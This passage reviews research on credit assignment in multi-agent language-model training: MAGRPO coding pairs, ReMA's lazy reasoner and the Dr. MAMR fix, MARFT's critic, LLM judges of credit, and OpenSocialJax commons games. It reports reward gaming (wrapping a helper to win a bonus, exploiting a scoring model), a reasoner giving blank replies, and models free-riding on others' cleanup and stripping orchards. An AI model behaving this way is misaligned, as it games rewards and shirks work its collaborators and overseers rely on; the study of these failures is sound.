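Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on pairs of small models that wrote Python programs together. One model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's work. The team earned reward for correct structure, valid syntax and passing tests, plus a bonus if the main function used the helper. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that are easy to divide.

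| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, no team training | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The team reward clearly taught the pairs to work together, but it is less certain whether a pair is better than one larger model. The highest scores came from pairs that received error reports and a second try, which the single models did not get. Without that help, the pair did better only on the problems chosen to suit teamwork.

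The bonus for using the helper also encouraged the main agent to merely wrap the helper's function in its own, because some HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to divide. An assessor who counted only the main function's calls to the helper would mistake this for cooperation.

### The agent that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, from November 2025, documents a lazy agent in detail. The study starts from ReMA, an earlier framework in which two agents, a planner and a reasoner, take turns on maths problems. The planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and the reasoner does the calculations. Both are the same network with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and ReMA gives the resulting advantage equally to every turn.

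In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE, of which there are $7!/(2! \times 2!) = 1260$. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated $7!/2! = 2520$ itself. The reasoner gave a blank reply, then repeated 2520 when the planner prompted it for the final answer. After the researchers' repair, the planner prompted the reasoner to count the letters, and the reasoner found both repetitions.

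The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and checking how much the model's probabilities for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the reasoner never to give empty replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

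The researchers trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which averages over turns, so each turn in an attempt with $T$ turns has a weight of $1/T$. Suppose two attempts start identically and reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four. The turn where they diverge has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one. Unless the update before weighting is at least twice as large in the longer attempt, training favours the shorter one. Attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns in the first 20 training steps.

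The study argues that short attempts also have an advantage when both fail, because training penalises them less. Its formula implies the opposite, since the larger weight on short attempts also increases their penalty. The averaging should therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems that the planner can solve alone. It would not have this effect without the shared reward, because a reasoner rewarded only for its own contribution would earn nothing for a blank reply.

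### Rewarding influence

The repaired system, Dr. MAMR, no longer divides by the number of turns. It also gives each turn a bonus for its influence on the next one, which the researchers calculate by comparing the probability of the next turn with and without the current turn in the context. The printed formula subtracts the two probabilities in the order that would reward having no influence, presumably by mistake. A single comparison depends heavily on wording, so they average the results over turns from different attempts that express nearly the same idea.

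With more discussion, the reasoner may also build on its own earlier mistakes, so the researchers taught it to discard its previous replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes the final answer more probable when that answer is correct, or less probable when it is wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Model size (parameters) | One model trained alone | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
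|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA did worse than a single model at every size, so adding the second agent hurt performance until the repair. Some of the gains come from very few questions. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter Dr. MAMR team solved six and the single model five. At 14 billion parameters, the single model still scored slightly higher than the team on two of the easier benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K.

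The researchers also removed parts of the repair one at a time. On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3% with the full repair, 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the averaging over turns restored, and 45.3% without the influence bonus. The averaging was therefore only part of the problem.

A confident mistake can also change what the other agent writes next, so the influence bonus can reward unhelpful turns. The reward for a correct answer has to counteract this, and the researchers weighted it ten times as heavily as the influence bonus. They also tried having a separate model score the quality of each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, probably because the agents had learned to exploit the scoring model.

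ReMA's training was also unstable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its reward fell to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's training remained stable. Laziness may not be the only cause of the instability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes other work in which ordinary GRPO was unstable with several agents, and normalising each agent's advantages separately fixed the problem.

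### A critic that follows the conversation

Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MARFT*, keep the central critic that MAGRPO leaves out. Their agents write in sequence, and each one sees what the earlier agents wrote. The method relies on a theorem that splits the whole team's advantage into one part per agent:

$$A(s, a^{1:n}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the task and $a^m$ is what agent $m$ writes. Each part is the change in the team's expected reward due to that agent's text, given what came before.

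Suppose the critic estimates that a team has a 40% chance of solving a problem. A good plan raises this to 70%, the solver's mistake lowers it to 20%, and a verifier then corrects the mistake, so the team succeeds. The planner's contribution is 0.3, the solver's is −0.5 and the verifier's is 0.8, which add up to the overall rise of 0.6. Under MAGRPO, all three would get the same positive advantage, and training would reinforce the solver's mistake.

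This works only if the critic can estimate the value of unfinished text. Liao and colleagues' critic does so after every token, which gives it much more to learn. They also don't discount rewards within a reply, because discounting would encourage shorter replies.

Liao and colleagues trained teams of two to four small models on maths and programming. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks for MARFT with shared weights and for independent learners, each with its own critic. The benchmarks use different scales, so the averages are only a rough guide.

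| Agents | No team training | Independent learners | MARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: planner and solver | 41.7 | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| 3: with a verifier | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| 4: with a reflector too | 40.2 | 42.3 | 45.9 |

MARFT scored higher than independent learning on every benchmark at every team size, but each score comes from a single trained team. Adding agents didn't reliably help. Liao and colleagues suggest that copies of one model tend to repeat each other's reasoning. Larger teams may also make it harder for the critic to estimate each agent's contribution.

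Assigned roles may not help either. When the researchers removed the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, the teams earned higher rewards for most of training in all six comparisons.

Liao and colleagues list inactive agents among the problems they want to solve, but they compare only the teams' scores. An influence test like the one in the ReMA study would show whether every agent contributes. They also don't compare the teams with a single trained model, so the results don't show that using a team helped.

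### A language model as the judge of credit

A language model can also assign credit to other learners. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use one to assign credit to ordinary reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds and a game with moving pistons. The team reward in these tasks is rare, but people can often tell by common sense which moves help.

In one task, two agents have to trigger two different switches to unlock a door. If one agent moves toward a switch while the other wanders off, a judge has no clear way to assess the team as a whole. Lin and colleagues therefore ask about one agent at a time. They describe the situation before and after a move, label that agent "ego" and the other "teammate", and ask whether the ego agent's action helped the team. The judge has to assume that the teammate will act as well as possible, because otherwise it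 might favour an agent that keeps changing its plans to suit an indecisive teammate.

These judgements train a scoring function $\sigma_i$ for each agent, or one function for agents that do the same job. If agent $i$ observes $o_i$ before a move and $o'_i$ after it, its reward is

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o'_i) - \sigma_i(o_i).$$

The scores are fitted so that a larger difference means a more consistent preference. If the judge picks the later situation 90% of the time, the difference is about 2.2. If its answers are split evenly, the difference is 0, so inconsistent judgments have little effect on training. An agent also can't collect reward by stepping back and forth between two situations, because going back cancels the gain.

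Lin and colleagues report that agents learned faster and earned higher returns than with existing methods, including hand-designed individual rewards. Smaller language models also worked as judges without a significant loss in performance. Repeating a question helps when the judge's answers are inconsistent, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Free-riding without a team reward

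In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, without training them for the games. They put five copies of the same model into a game and told each copy that only the apples it ate itself would count. The games were versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In the cleaning game, for example, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste.

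Each game had five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's scores. After each trial, every agent wrote a short list of lessons, which it received in the next trial.

Most teams improved sharply after the first trial, once they knew the tools. After that, fewer agents did most of the cleaning in nearly every team. Each team's total cleaning in the second and fifth trials suggests whether its agents were free-riding or dividing the labour.

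| Model | Total cleaning | Returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held steady or rose | Division of labour |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

The eighth model, Qwen3.5-4B, cleaned more over time because it was still learning to use the tools.

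The agents' notes show how free-riding began. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, and concluded that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Another copy in the same trial cleared 49 patches of waste and ate nothing. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents credit their apples to harvesting because they see only their own rewards. The notes may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, but they affect it, since the agent reads them in the next trial.

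In the harvest game, every team stripped the orchard before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 made it last longest, with an average return of 13.5 per agent compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. After the first trial, one of its agents decided never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile, and their orchards ran out sooner. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

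Guo and colleagues also put five different models into one game. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 took on a growing share of the work while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. This mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude's return was far lower than in a team of its own copies. In the harvest game, Claude's restraint did not protect the apples, and it soon stopped holding back. The study ran only three games per model in each environment, so small differences between models mean little.

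ReMA's reasoner was a lazy agent, while the GPT-6-Luna agent that ate 39 apples was a free-rider. Better credit assignment helped the reasoner, but it would only reinforce the free-rider's behavior.

Changing the agents' instructions can help reduce free-riding. In the tests behind Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams, teams of GPT-6-Luna agents with cooperative instructions earned more in both games than teams with selfish instructions. But in the harvest game, an agent always earned more with selfish instructions than it would have with cooperative ones, so a selfish agent could still exploit the group.

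Developers could also train language models on partly shared rewards or penalise inequality in these games, because each agent gets its own score, unlike in a maths problem. Guo and colleagues tested only models with fixed weights, while MAGRPO, MARFT and Dr. MAMR all start from a single team outcome. None of these studies shows whether the values of $s$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that work for small game-playing networks would also suit language models.
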